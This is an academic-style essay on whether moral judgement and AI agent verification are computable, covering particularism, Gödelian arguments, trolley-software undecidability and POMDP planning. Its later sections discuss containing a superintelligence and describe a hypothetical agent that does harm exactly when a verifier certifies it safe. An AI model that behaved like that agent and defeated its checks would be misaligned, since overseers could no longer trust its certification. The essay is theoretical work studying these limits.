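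The philosopher Selim Berker attributes a much stronger claim to particularists: nothing finite can express how the reasons in a situation combine into an overall verdict. If this claim covers programs, which are finite, then act evaluation is uncomputable. Berker also thinks the claim creates a problem for particularists. They explain a reason as something that counts in favour of an act, and he finds it hard to say what "counting in favour" means if there is no general way in which reasons add up. A more cautious version avoids this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes it as perhaps the strongest defensible version. It holds that moral thought does not depend on principles, and that a perfect judge would need far more than a grasp of them. This is compatible with computability, because a program can also work without moral principles.

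### What people learn from examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with a simple case. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. Finally she learns that many more people died as a result, and goes back to her first verdict. Descriptive information is plainly driving her judgement, and the three philosophers argue that it must do so in a patterned way. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularism against them and sets out their argument, which goes roughly as follows:

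1. People learn a word like "wrong" from finitely many examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that wrong acts have something in common, which learners pick up.
4. So a pattern connects descriptions of acts with moral verdicts, though it may be enormously complex.

Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Some might share feature F1, others F2 and others F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games then share the feature of having F1 or F2 or F3, and that wrong acts could share a feature of this kind.

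Tsu objects, following Jay Garfield, that a feature people can learn ought to be short and clear, yet hardly anyone has tried to state one for games. If the feature is too complicated to state, we need an account of how people learn it. That was a reasonable demand in 2012, but language models now partly meet it. They learn from examples and match people's verdicts on new cases about as closely as people match each other's, although nobody can state the pattern they have learned. People may learn quite differently, but a pattern doesn't have to be short or statable to be learnable.

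McDowell worried instead that if a pupil must learn a hidden pattern by extracting a universal formula from a few examples, her learning looks like a lucky guess. He preferred to say that teaching changes her sensitivity to similarities between situations. This is also a fair description of many learning programs, because training adjusts which cases they treat alike without requiring them to guess a formula.

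The pattern argument does not show that moral evaluation is computable. Programs that halt share a property that students can learn from a handful of examples, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Some philosophers also hold that moral skill can fail in completely novel circumstances. If so, people's competence is evidence of a pattern only in the cases where they are competent.

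### Verdicts with no short rule

There may be an algorithm for right action even if there is no rule that anyone could write down. Suppose that exactly twenty yes-or-no facts about an act matter morally, such as whether it breaks a promise and whether it endangers a life. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers. Call this number N. A complete set of verdicts is then a string of N binary digits, with 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so there are 2ᴺ possible sets of verdicts.

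If we write programs in binary, fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ of them are more than ten digits shorter than an N-digit table of verdicts. Each program prints at most one table, so fewer than one table in 1,024 has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. No principle usefully summarises the verdicts in any of the other tables, but a program that contains the table can look up every verdict.

The problem can also have infinitely many inputs. If each case is a text of any length that begins by answering the twenty questions, and the verdict depends only on those answers, act evaluation is still decidable and its shortest program is still about a million digits long. With forty questions instead of twenty, the table would have over a trillion digits.

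Morality is probably not a random table of verdicts, because nobody could learn such a table from examples. Knowing half a million of the verdicts would not help anyone predict the rest. If people do learn morality from examples, what they learn is more orderly than a random table, even if it is far too long for a book of rules. Anything between a random table and a book of rules can be computable.

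A rule can be short even if no algorithm can apply it in every case. "A program is safe if it never issues a harmful command" is one sentence long, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe by that rule. So whether people can codify morality and whether a machine can compute it are separate questions.

### The argument against autonomous weapons

The distinction matters in the debate over weapons that choose their own targets. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used uncodifiability to argue against such weapons in a 2015 paper. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs the argument with two premises, that a weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, and that moral judgement is not codifiable. Purves and colleagues support the second premise by citing McDowell, Dancy and others. They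 say little about the first, apparently because designers program robots with step-by-step instructions.

"Codifiable" has to mean different things in the two premises. McDowell and Dancy deny that anyone could state moral judgement as a list of principles. But a robot can judge well if some list of instructions produces the right judgements, and those instructions need not be moral principles. In a machine-learning system, for instance, the programmer's instructions describe how to adjust numbers to fit a set of examples. Philosophical Disquisitions makes this reply and adds that a program simulating a human brain would not need a list of moral principles either.

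Purves and colleagues concede that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes of other kinds. The blog gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow, misreads the battlefield and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues answer that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons as well as to hit the right targets. This may be correct, but it concerns what it takes to be a moral agent, and a machine could lack the right reasons and still compute every verdict correctly.

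They also say that their claims hold "for future iterations of AI into perpetuity". To establish that, they would need to show that some limit applies to all programs, including those that learn, but not to people.

### The Gödelian argument

One candidate for such a limit comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, those axioms leave some arithmetical truth unproved. For each such set F, he showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

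The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this result separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989. The argument can take this form:

1. Suppose that some Turing machine lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that a certain mathematician can establish. These are then the theorems of some set of axioms F.
2. F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic.
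3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So she can establish a sentence that the machine does not list, which contradicts step 1.

The usual objection is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F proves this conditional as well, so the mathematician has no advantage yet. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. Since F contains everything she can establish in arithmetic, she has to know that her own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. The core objection, as Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) summarise it in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege's work gives this some support. He built arithmetic on axioms he took to be laws of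 logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

The mathematician would also need to know which F describes her, and F could be as complicated as her brain. The argument shows only that if she is a consistent machine, she cannot both know exactly which machine she is and prove that it is consistent. A machine could be subject to the same limit on self-knowledge.

If the argument had worked, it would have undermined the argument from physicalism, which assumes that a Turing machine can simulate a brain. It would still have had little bearing on ethics unless someone also showed that correct moral verdicts depend on the ability to recognise Gödel sentences as true. Telling a kind act from a cruel one does not seem to involve Gödel sentences.

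Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen reject Penrose's version of the argument in their 2003 book *Superminds*, but go further than he does. They hold that people can hypercompute, meaning compute functions no Turing machine can, and also have conscious experiences that no computation captures. One of their arguments concerns logics with infinitely long formulas. In such a logic, "there are finitely many stars" becomes an endless chain: there is at most one star, or at most two, or at most three, and so on. Logicians prove theorems about these formulas, while a Turing machine could never finish reading one. But logicians couldn't either. They work with finite descriptions of the formulas and write finite proofs, which a program can check.

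In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues tried again, using the busy beaver problem. One form of it is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take, starting on a blank tape, before it halts. No program gives the answer for every n. Bringsjord and colleagues argued that if people can find the answer for one value of n, they can eventually find it for the next, and so for every n. An online collaboration settled the case of five states in 2024. However, the usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot settle the case of 748 states. People would need new axioms and would have to know that those axioms do not give a false answer, which is the same difficulty that the Gödelian argument faces.

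### A drone that might never decide

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the halting problem to moral decisions made by machines that infer their moral principles from data about human behaviour. Such a machine has to determine whether an action has a given moral property, and the action must be consistent with all the machine's earlier moral commitments.

Passamonti gives the example of a military drone that must destroy military targets, above all aircraft, while minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. After it decides to strike an airbase, civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields, and the drone has to reconsider. If its calculations never finish, it will carry out its last decision and strike, even though it never decided to kill the civilians.

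To rule this out, Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that could determine in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no machine can do this for every agent and situation. Passamonti concludes that such agents cannot be moral agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will always reach a decision.

The theorem does not support this conclusion. It rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but engineers only have to guarantee that their own drone will reach a decision. They can ensure that it always halts by giving it a time limit and a default action, such as "if there is no answer within half a second, abort". The drone in the example already has a default, and the danger comes from the choice to make that default carrying on with the strike. Machines that learn from data are often especially easy to bound.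 For a language model, a cap on the length of its answers is enough.

Passamonti might answer that an agent which falls back on a default has not made a decision. In the example, the drone does carry on as if the civilians were not there. But a rule to abort when in doubt can be reasonable, and a careful officer might adopt the same one. A time limit ensures an answer but not a right one, so the designers still have to choose the default well.

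The comparison with people is also weak. Passamonti writes that "a human operator would always decide on a new action", but gives no argument for this, and people do sometimes freeze. If human brains are computable, a checker that worked for every possible brain would run into the halting problem as well. If they aren't, it still does not follow that people always reach a decision. Requiring absolute certainty in all circumstances would probably exclude every human from moral agency.

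Passamonti's argument also conflates agent verification, which includes predicting whether the drone will reach a decision, with act evaluation, which is the drone's own task. Engineers can build a pocket calculator that adds correctly without having a general halting checker.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

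The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that takes any program, always finishes, and answers "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know":

1. Write a program P that runs A on P's own text. If A answers "halts", P loops forever. If A gives any other answer, P stops.
2. If A answered "halts", P would loop and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it does not answer "halts".
3. Therefore P stops.

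People who trust A can follow these steps to conclude that P halts, but A can never report this without making it false. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish. A similar result holds for harm, provided that A always finishes and does nothing harmful itself. If P does harm whenever A labels it harmless, and otherwise does nothing, then A cannot certify P as harmless, although anyone who trusts A can work out that it is.

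Setting a time limit does not get round this theorem, although it works for Passamonti's drone. For any number of steps T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps. People who trust A have a short proof of this, but A cannot confirm it accurately without running for nearly T steps itself. Another version of the theorem lets the system give probabilities, as long as they are within 0.25 of the truth. If such a system always finishes, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99% but for which the system never gives an answer.

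The theorem depends heavily on its definition of trust. Without assuming that A is accurate, people can prove only that if A is accurate, then P halts. To count as having solved the problem, they need to drop the "if", and the definition lets them do so because they already assume that A is accurate. It makes no difference whether they have good evidence for this or are just lucky. If only the conditional counted as proved, people would have no provably correct solution that A lacked, and the theorem would not follow. The Gödelian argument needs the same step, but Panigrahy and Sharan state it openly as an assumption and claim much less. They say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI system.

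The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, because a system that fails even once does not meet it, even if the failure is on a program designed to make that system fail. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A human is not needed to solve the problem it fails on, because a second machine that takes A's accuracy as an axiom can also prove that P halts, although a new program will then defeat the second machine.

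People can be in A's position too. In a 1962 reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but this hardly shows that they reason better than Lucas.

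## The case that judging an act can require solving an undecidable problem

Englert and colleagues argue that even when an act's rightness is clear once the facts are known, working out those facts can require solving a problem that no algorithm solves. They use four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway vehicle from one group of people towards another. Their argument is not about human abilities, unlike the arguments for human insight, which are meant to show that people can judge what machines cannot.

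### Four trolleys

In the first case, a trolley is heading toward children at play. A bystander can switch it to another track, where it would severely injure several workmen. Neither option is simply right, although philosophers argue about which is the lesser evil.

In the other three cases one option is better, but something prevents the agent from recognising it. In the second case, the switch is set to send the trolley safely onto an abandoned track, but a notorious villain is standing beside it, apparently about to redirect the trolley towards the workmen. The bystander is too far away to stop her except by shooting. In fact she is about to renounce evil and let the trolley pass, so it would be better not to shoot. Nobody can know this in time, because she has not yet made up her mind.

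In the third case, the villain is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move, so shooting the villain would injure her needlessly. The facts are settled, but the bystander doesn't know about the rust.

In the fourth case, no relevant information is missing. The railway repairs the switch and installs automatic controls, and the engineer who wrote the software turns out to be the villain, who says she has reformed. She delivers the software in person and hands over all of its source code, but it might still send a trolley towards the workmen on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. A robot must decide whether to keep her in custody. Englert and colleagues stipulate that it should release her if the software never directs a trolley onto a closed track, whatever signals it receives, and hold her otherwise. Exactly one of these acts is right, and the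 code determines which, but no algorithm can make the right choice for every program she might have written.

No single yes-or-no question can defeat every computer, though Englert and colleagues sometimes write as if a single situation does. Their proof shows that every robot fails on some software, but not necessarily the same software. The class of inputs is infinite because the engineer can write any program she likes. Englert and colleagues decline to say whether a human guard would do better.

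### Why no robot can check all the switch software

The robot has to determine whether a particular instruction in the control software ever runs, not whether the software halts, because control software is supposed to run indefinitely. Such hidden instructions exist in practice. The Michelangelo virus, for example, activated only on a certain date.

The task looks easier if the engineer truthfully promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning that for some fixed number c it deals with any sequence of n signals in at most c·n + c steps. Endless loops are then impossible, and the robot can find out what the software does with any given sequence by running it. Proposition 10 of the paper establishes that the problem is undecidable even so. The proof turns any halting question into a question about switch software:

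1. Take any program B and any input y for it.
2. Write switch software A that contains both. When A receives a sequence of n signals, it simulates the first n steps of B on y.
3. If B halts within those n steps, A directs the trolley onto the closed track. Otherwise A leaves the switch alone.
4. With a careful way of counting steps, the simulation takes time proportional to n, so A keeps the engineer's promise.
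5. If B halts at step t, every sequence of t or more signals makes A do harm. If B never halts, no sequence does.
6. A robot that could always tell whether such software is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The promise makes every run short, but it doesn't limit the number of possible inputs. If B halts at step 1,000,000, the software behaves perfectly in every test with fewer than a million signals. Harmfulness is still semi-decidable, since a robot can try longer and longer sequences of signals until it finds one that causes harm. But a robot that never makes a mistake must keep some harmless engineers in custody forever.

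Limiting the number of inputs makes the problem decidable. If the railway scraps the controls after 40 yes-or-no signals, there are only about 2.2 trillion sequences to try.

The result also depends on what makes it right to hold someone. In Englert and colleagues' argument, it depends on what the software would do. A lawyer might say instead that nobody may detain a person for more than two days without evidence against her, and a robot can easily follow that rule. Judging the act is undecidable here only if its rightness depends on facts that no algorithm can always find.

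### Consequences with no time limit

Under consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, judging an act can require knowing whether a program halts. The online discussion *Does the Utility Function Halt?* asks whether a universe in which a program halts is better than one in which it wastes energy in an endless loop. Suppose a finished run is always worth the energy it uses and an endless run is pure waste. Then starting the program is better than not starting it exactly when the program halts, so a method that could compare these two acts for every program would solve the halting problem.

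If only consequences before a deadline count, the comparison is computable, because one can simulate the program up to the deadline and check what it does. The comparison can be undecidable only if the consequences that matter could come at any time.

Undecidability can arise without any mention of programs. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay on rational preference, describes an agent who gains 10 units of value by pressing a button on any day it likes, but loses 10 if it never does. No algorithm can calculate the value of every possible future for this agent, because a record of days without a press, however long, doesn't show whether a press will come later. The agent's choice is still easy, because it can press the button today.

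A critical review of the essay considers a button that goes down on day n if a randomly chosen Turing machine halts after n steps. Forecasting whether the button will ever go down requires the probability that a random machine halts, which no program can calculate to any desired accuracy. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs to value futures this way, but a consequentialist who thinks a benefit counts equally whenever it arrives already does something similar.

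### Exactly best and nearly best

Suppose a tank holds enough of a chemical to make someone ill for one day. Pressing a button starts a program, and half of the remaining chemical breaks down with each step the program takes. If the program halts at step t, a valve opens and the rest of the chemical escapes, causing 2⁻ᵗ days of illness. If the program never halts, nothing escapes. Pressing the button has no other effects, and leaving it alone does no harm.

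Pressing the button is as good as leaving it alone only if the program never halts. A method that identified all the best acts for every such program would therefore solve the halting problem.

Someone who accepts an outcome within 1/1000 of a day of the best one needs to run the program for only nine steps. If it halts by then, she knows exactly how much harm it would do. If it doesn't, the harm is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, of a day. Eight steps would not be enough, because the program might halt at the ninth and cause 1/512 of a day of illness. She would need nineteen steps to get within a millionth of a day.

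She could also avoid the problem by leaving the button alone, which is certain to be one of the best acts. But in some similar cases, even choosing a best act is uncomputable. Suppose she has to press either a red button or a green one, and both start the same program. If the program halts at step t and prints "red", pressing red does 2⁻ᵗ days of harm and pressing green does none. If it prints "green", the reverse is true. If it never halts, both are harmless.

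Suppose some algorithm could always choose a least harmful button. One could then write a program that runs this algorithm on the program's own text and prints whichever colour the algorithm chooses. The program halts, the chosen button does harm and the other doesn't, so the algorithm chose wrongly. Therefore no algorithm can always choose a least harmful button, even though either choice is acceptable when there is a tie. Nine steps are again enough to get within 1/1000 of a day.

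Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that for agents with finitely many available actions, if an algorithm can calculate the value of each action to any desired accuracy, an algorithm can also choose an action within any fixed margin of the best. They also show that choosing an exactly best action can be harder, by up to one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because estimates alone cannot confirm exact ties. They remark that trying to detect ties "seems like a waste of resources", since people rarely mind a slightly worse action.

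Stenseke is less willing to accept approximation. He concentrates on exact solutions, partly because consequentialism prescribes the best act and partly because anyone who accepts less has to justify how much less. He imagines a dilemma where the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation achieves only 50. The worry is fair when the error is large and nobody can reduce it. It has little force in the case of the tank, where the agent chooses her own margin of error and can make it a thousand times smaller with ten more steps.

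She could instead adopt the economist Herbert Simon's satisficing, which Lopez-Wild describes in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* as setting a threshold of expected utility that is "good enough". But a sharp threshold can bring the difficulty back. Suppose an act is permissible if it does at most 1/1000 of a day of harm, and this act does exactly 1/1000 if the program never halts, and 1/1000 plus 2⁻ᵗ if it halts at step t. The act is then permissible only if the program never halts. Approximation helps only if either verdict is acceptable within some band around the threshold.

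One might also doubt that 2⁻¹⁰⁰ days of illness is a harm at all. If harms below some definite size don't count, running the program for long enough settles whether pressing the button in the original case does any harm that counts. So the gap between exact and approximate maximising in this example matters only if arbitrarily small harms make a moral difference.

### When even approximation fails

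Suppose the chemical does not break down, so that a halt at any step causes a full day of illness. Watching the program no longer helps, because even after a trillion steps without a halt, the harm still to come could be a full day or nothing. We could use an estimate within a third of a day of the truth to determine whether the program halts, so no algorithm can provide such an estimate for every program.

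Discounting removes this obstacle. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, and there is a limit to how good or bad any year can be, then everything after the first 688 years carries less than 1/1000 of the total weight, and a planner who accepts that margin of error can ignore it. Leike and Hutter use such a cut-off, the "effective horizon", to prove that near-optimal choice is computable when the agent knows a program for the probabilities in its environment. But many utilitarians, including Henry Sidgwick, have held that the date of a benefit makes no difference to its value. They cannot use this cut-off, and refusing to discount also makes infinite futures hard to rank.

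Unbounded stakes cause a different problem. Suppose the chemical doubles with each step, so that a halt at step t causes 2ᵗ days of illness, and the agent thinks the probability of a halt at step t is 2⁻ᵗ. Each step then adds 2⁻ᵗ × 2ᵗ = 1 day to the expected harm, and the total has no limit. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves a more general result for an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include every computable function. If the agent's utility function is unbounded, then under some further assumptions, one of which he concedes may not be plausible, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so there is no best value to approximate.

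Approximation can fail even when rewards are bounded and the agent acts for only a short time. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every environment a program could produce and gives more weight to those with simpler descriptions. Leike and Hutter construct a version of AIXI that repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one of its possible environments, the first action gives a reward of 1/2, while the second gives 1 if a certain search eventually succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Any policy that always came within 1/9 of the best value could be used to solve an undecidable problem. The difficulty is that no algorithm can calculate the agent's expectations accurately enough.

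### Planning with hidden information

Uncomputable choices also arise in planning problems that don't mention programs. Suppose a doctor cannot observe a patient's condition directly. At each visit she chooses a treatment, the condition changes with known probabilities, and a test gives her a clue about it. There are finitely many conditions, treatments and test results. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and use such models for robot navigation, speech recognition and medical treatment. The doctor might ask whether any plan gives the patient a better than 60% chance of recovery.

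Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm answers this kind of question for every such problem. They adapted an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, which correspond to a doctor who has no tests. Her plan is a list of treatments, and simple arithmetic gives any list's chance of success. But there are infinitely many lists, and no computable limit on how long a good enough one might have to be. Searching through them will find a good enough list if there is one, but may never establish that there isn't. The switch software has the same difficulty, with sequences of signals in place of treatments. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains, a planner who cannot limit the length of a solution in advance has to treat the problem as one with an infinite horizon and no discounting.

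Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) name the two assumptions behind their results in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, a longer version of the work. The agent acts over an infinite or indefinite period, and it has only probabilistic information about the state of the world. Both assumptions are necessary. As Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, an algorithm can quickly find the highest possible chance of recovery if the doctor can always observe the patient's condition. If she has a fixed number of visits, the problem is decidable, although known algorithms can take exponentially long.

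With hidden information, the prospects for exact and approximate answers depend on the goal:

| The planner's goal | Can an algorithm always decide whether some plan beats a given threshold? | Can an algorithm always approximate the best achievable value? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
| Highest total reward, with later rewards discounted | No | Yes |
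| Best chance of avoiding a bad state forever | No | Yes |
| Best chance of eventually reaching a good state | No | No |
| Highest average reward in the long run | No | No |

Fijalkow and colleagues explain that no algorithm can tell in every case whether the best plan for reaching a good state succeeds more than two thirds of the time or less than one third, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. An algorithm can, however, always approximate the best chance of staying out of a bad state forever. So an agent whose only duty is to avoid a disaster can estimate its best possible chance of success, while an agent whose duty is to achieve something eventually may be unable to.

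Being cautious doesn't restore decidability. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that threshold questions about total and long-run average reward remain undecidable across a range of attitudes to risk. For a planner who judges plans by the average of their worst outcomes, the question is undecidable even when future rewards are discounted.

Better information does help. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, prove that an algorithm can approximate the long-run average if there is always some chance that the next observation will reveal the exact state. A sensor that sometimes reports nothing but is never wrong can provide this. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a good state if the agent can keep track of the state once it has learned it. A doctor might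 be in this position if her patient's disease is unknown but does not change, and she can observe everything else that matters.

Stenseke applies the work of Madani and colleagues to consequentialism. It fits because a consequentialist who counts every future effect of an act has incomplete information and no date at which to stop counting. If people can name in advance a date by which the world will end, the time horizon is finite and the problem is decidable, though far too large for anyone to solve.

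### The objection that the cases are contrived

One objection is that nobody meets problems like these in ordinary life. Englert and colleagues admit that their railway case is artificial, and say that such cases "might or might not be rare". Undecidability means that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, but it doesn't determine how often an algorithm fails.

They also point out that it is hard to say what "rare" means here, asking "How many are 'most', out of infinitely many?" The answer can depend on how people write programs down. Suppose a computer stops at once unless a program's text begins with the letters "GO". Then, with 256 possible characters, only one text in 65,536 could cause difficulty, and the halting problem looks easy almost everywhere. If the computer doesn't require those letters, the easy texts disappear from the count, although people can still write the same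 programs. So a simple count of cases supports neither the objection nor the reply to it.

How often hard cases arise depends on who produces them. A good checker may hardly ever fail on software from ordinary engineers, but a villain who has studied the robot can use the proof of the halting theorem to write a program designed to defeat it. Englert and colleagues give a military example in which someone has a motive to do this. Terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and caused crashes that killed hundreds of people. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the software and use deadly force if and only if it is malicious.

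Even so, software that causes a crash only after 10¹⁰⁰ signals would be useless to terrorists. The drone only has to determine whether the software will do harm within the vehicle's working life. That question is decidable, but answering it may take far too long, so the practical danger is slow computation rather than undecidability.

The examples also restrict the agent to two options. A railway that cannot tell whether some software is safe could buy simpler controls that have been proven safe, and a drone might be able to disable a vehicle without killing anyone. Extra options often remove the need to answer the original question, even though it remains undecidable.

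The claim that a machine with all the information could always recognise the right act is still false, because one class of counterexamples is enough to refute it, however contrived they are. Englert and colleagues also think their result strengthens the case for banning autonomous weapons, partly because governments might use the theorem to excuse a machine's crimes. That worry about blame is reasonable, but the theorem is no reason to prefer human soldiers, who would have to judge the same software and would probably make more mistakes.

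## Whether an agent can be proved to be moral

The robot in Englert and colleagues' railway case has to judge only one act, but the right answer depends on what the engineer's software would do in every situation it could encounter. Determining this is agent verification, which several writers have argued is impossible for advanced AI.

### A program that computes and then does harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues ask whether people could contain a machine far more intelligent than themselves. They treat the machine as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the result of its calculations. Containing it would require a control program that lets R act on D if and only if this harms nobody. The control program would have to solve what they call the harming problem, which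 is to determine, given R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans.

Their proof that this problem is undecidable works like the proof of Rice's theorem. A program called HaltHarm takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I and, if T halts, carries out a fixed harmful act. The calculation itself harms nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. A program that solved the harming problem would therefore solve the halting problem.

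HaltHarm stays the same and only its input changes. So even for one known program, a few lines long, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the program will do harm.

The step from HaltHarm to superintelligence is weaker. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its instructions include at least one harmful operation. But a machine that can do both need not do one after the other. A bookkeeper with enough paper can simulate any Turing machine and can also push someone down the stairs, but it doesn't follow that there is any calculation after which she would do so. The proof covers a machine that would obey the order "run this program and, if it finishes, hurt someone". A machine with the same abilities might refuse all such orders, and it might be possible to prove that machine harmless.

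Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, requiring the control program to prevent all harm and allow every harmless run. Their theorem rules out only containment that meets both conditions. A program that blocked every run it could not show to be harmless would prevent all harm, but it would block some harmless runs. Total isolation would prevent harm too, though they point out that it would mean giving up the machine's benefits.

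Lorin Brennan made a legal version of the argument in *AI Ethical Compliance Is Undecidable* (2023), and concluded that no general procedure can determine in advance whether an AI system will comply with an ethical rule. This would be a serious problem for a regulator who had to judge every possible system correctly. Most regulators don't have to, because they can reject a safe product if the applicant fails to show that it is safe.

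### An agent that does the opposite

A second proof constructs an agent that a given verifier gets wrong. The agent resembles Panigrahy and Sharan's program for defeating a harm checker, except that here the verifier may run forever. Let V be any program that reads an agent's code and may certify the agent as harmless. Agent G obtains a copy of its own code, by the same trick that lets a program print its own text, and runs V on it. If V certifies G, G does harm, so the certificate is false. If V rejects G or runs forever, G does no harm, so V has failed to certify a harmless agent. Any verifier that never issues a false certificate must therefore fail to certify at least one harmless agent.

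Adding G to a list of exceptions fixes the mistake about G, but the amended verifier is a new program, and another agent can consult that one. Keeping V secret might help against a real opponent, but it doesn't affect the theorem, because G exists as a possible program whether or not anyone can write it.

G needs time, however. If V takes an hour to examine an agent and the agent has to act within a second, G cannot consult V first unless it can delay the harm. The proofs so far have ignored how long an agent takes, and Fox thinks this matters a great deal.

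### What a machine computes and how it does so

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which they take to mean that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, including "harms humans" and "displays superintelligence". This reading is too broad, because the number of states a machine has is a non-trivial property that can be decided by counting them. Fox replies with a more careful classification.

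Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Semantic traits concern what a machine computes, while syntactic traits also concern how it does so. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable. If every trait people wanted in a machine were semantic, having all of them would also be a semantic trait, so no algorithm could decide which machines had them all, unless every machine did or none did.

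Some properties people want in a machine, such as not leaking secrets, are clearly not semantic. Suppose one machine writes a launch code on its tape, erases it and prints a harmless answer, while another prints the same answer without writing the code. They compute the same function, but anyone watching the first machine's tape could have read the code.

Fox argues that being moral is probably syntactic as well. Fox defines a moral machine as one whose outputs lead to morally responsible actions and which computes those outputs in a morally responsible way, for instance without needing a data centre the size of the Earth. It must also act in time. Fox imagines a self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board and less than a second to choose its path. It can go straight over a 400-metre bluff, or it can stop by hitting either a cyclist at 30 km/h or, head-on, a car full of elderly people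 at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If it deliberates too long, it goes over the bluff, which Fox considers the worst outcome. One late decision wouldn't make a machine or a human driver immoral, but a machine that was too slow in almost every serious case would constantly do wrong, however good its eventual answers were.

Fox therefore conjectures that there is a computable time limit, which may depend on the length of the input, within which every moral machine finishes. The rest of the argument is simple:

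1. Take any moral machine and add pointless loops to its program. The new machine computes the same function, and one can make it as slow as one likes.
2. With enough loops, it exceeds the time limit, so it is not moral.
3. Two machines can therefore compute the same function although only one of them is moral.
4. So being moral is a syntactic trait, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

If the conjecture is right, this is a good reply to anyone who relies on Rice's theorem alone. The conjecture is plausible, but "moral" might be too loose a notion for an exact limit to exist.

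### Quick agents can still be undecidable

Fox's argument defeats one proof that morality is undecidable. Fox doesn't claim that it shows morality is decidable, and it doesn't, because a syntactic trait can also be undecidable. One such trait is "has an even number of states and never does harm". Adding an idle state to a machine with an odd number of states makes the number even without changing the machine's behaviour, so an algorithm that recognised this trait could also recognise harmless machines in general.

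Fox offers a test for proving some syntactic traits undecidable. It applies when a trait contains every machine for at least one function, plus a finite number of machines that do not belong to such a complete set. Fox suggests that being moral might meet these conditions. But if the conjecture about time is right, every function has programs that are too slow to be moral. There is then no function for which the trait contains every machine, so the test cannot apply.

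The linear-time trolley result is more useful here because it gives a trait that no algorithm can decide, even though Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. Software has this trait if it always keeps within a time limit that grows with the number of signals and never sends a trolley onto the closed track. The trait is time-bounded, so by Fox's own argument it is syntactic. But the switch software that Englert and colleagues construct always keeps within such a limit, so deciding whether it has the trait means deciding whether it is harmless, which would solve the halting problem.

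A similar construction is a problem for most definitions of a moral agent. Suppose an agent that everyone accepts as moral is modified so that it runs one more step of some program B each time it makes a decision, and does something terrible if B ever halts. The modified agent is hardly slower than the original. If it is moral exactly when B never halts, no algorithm can recognise moral agents.

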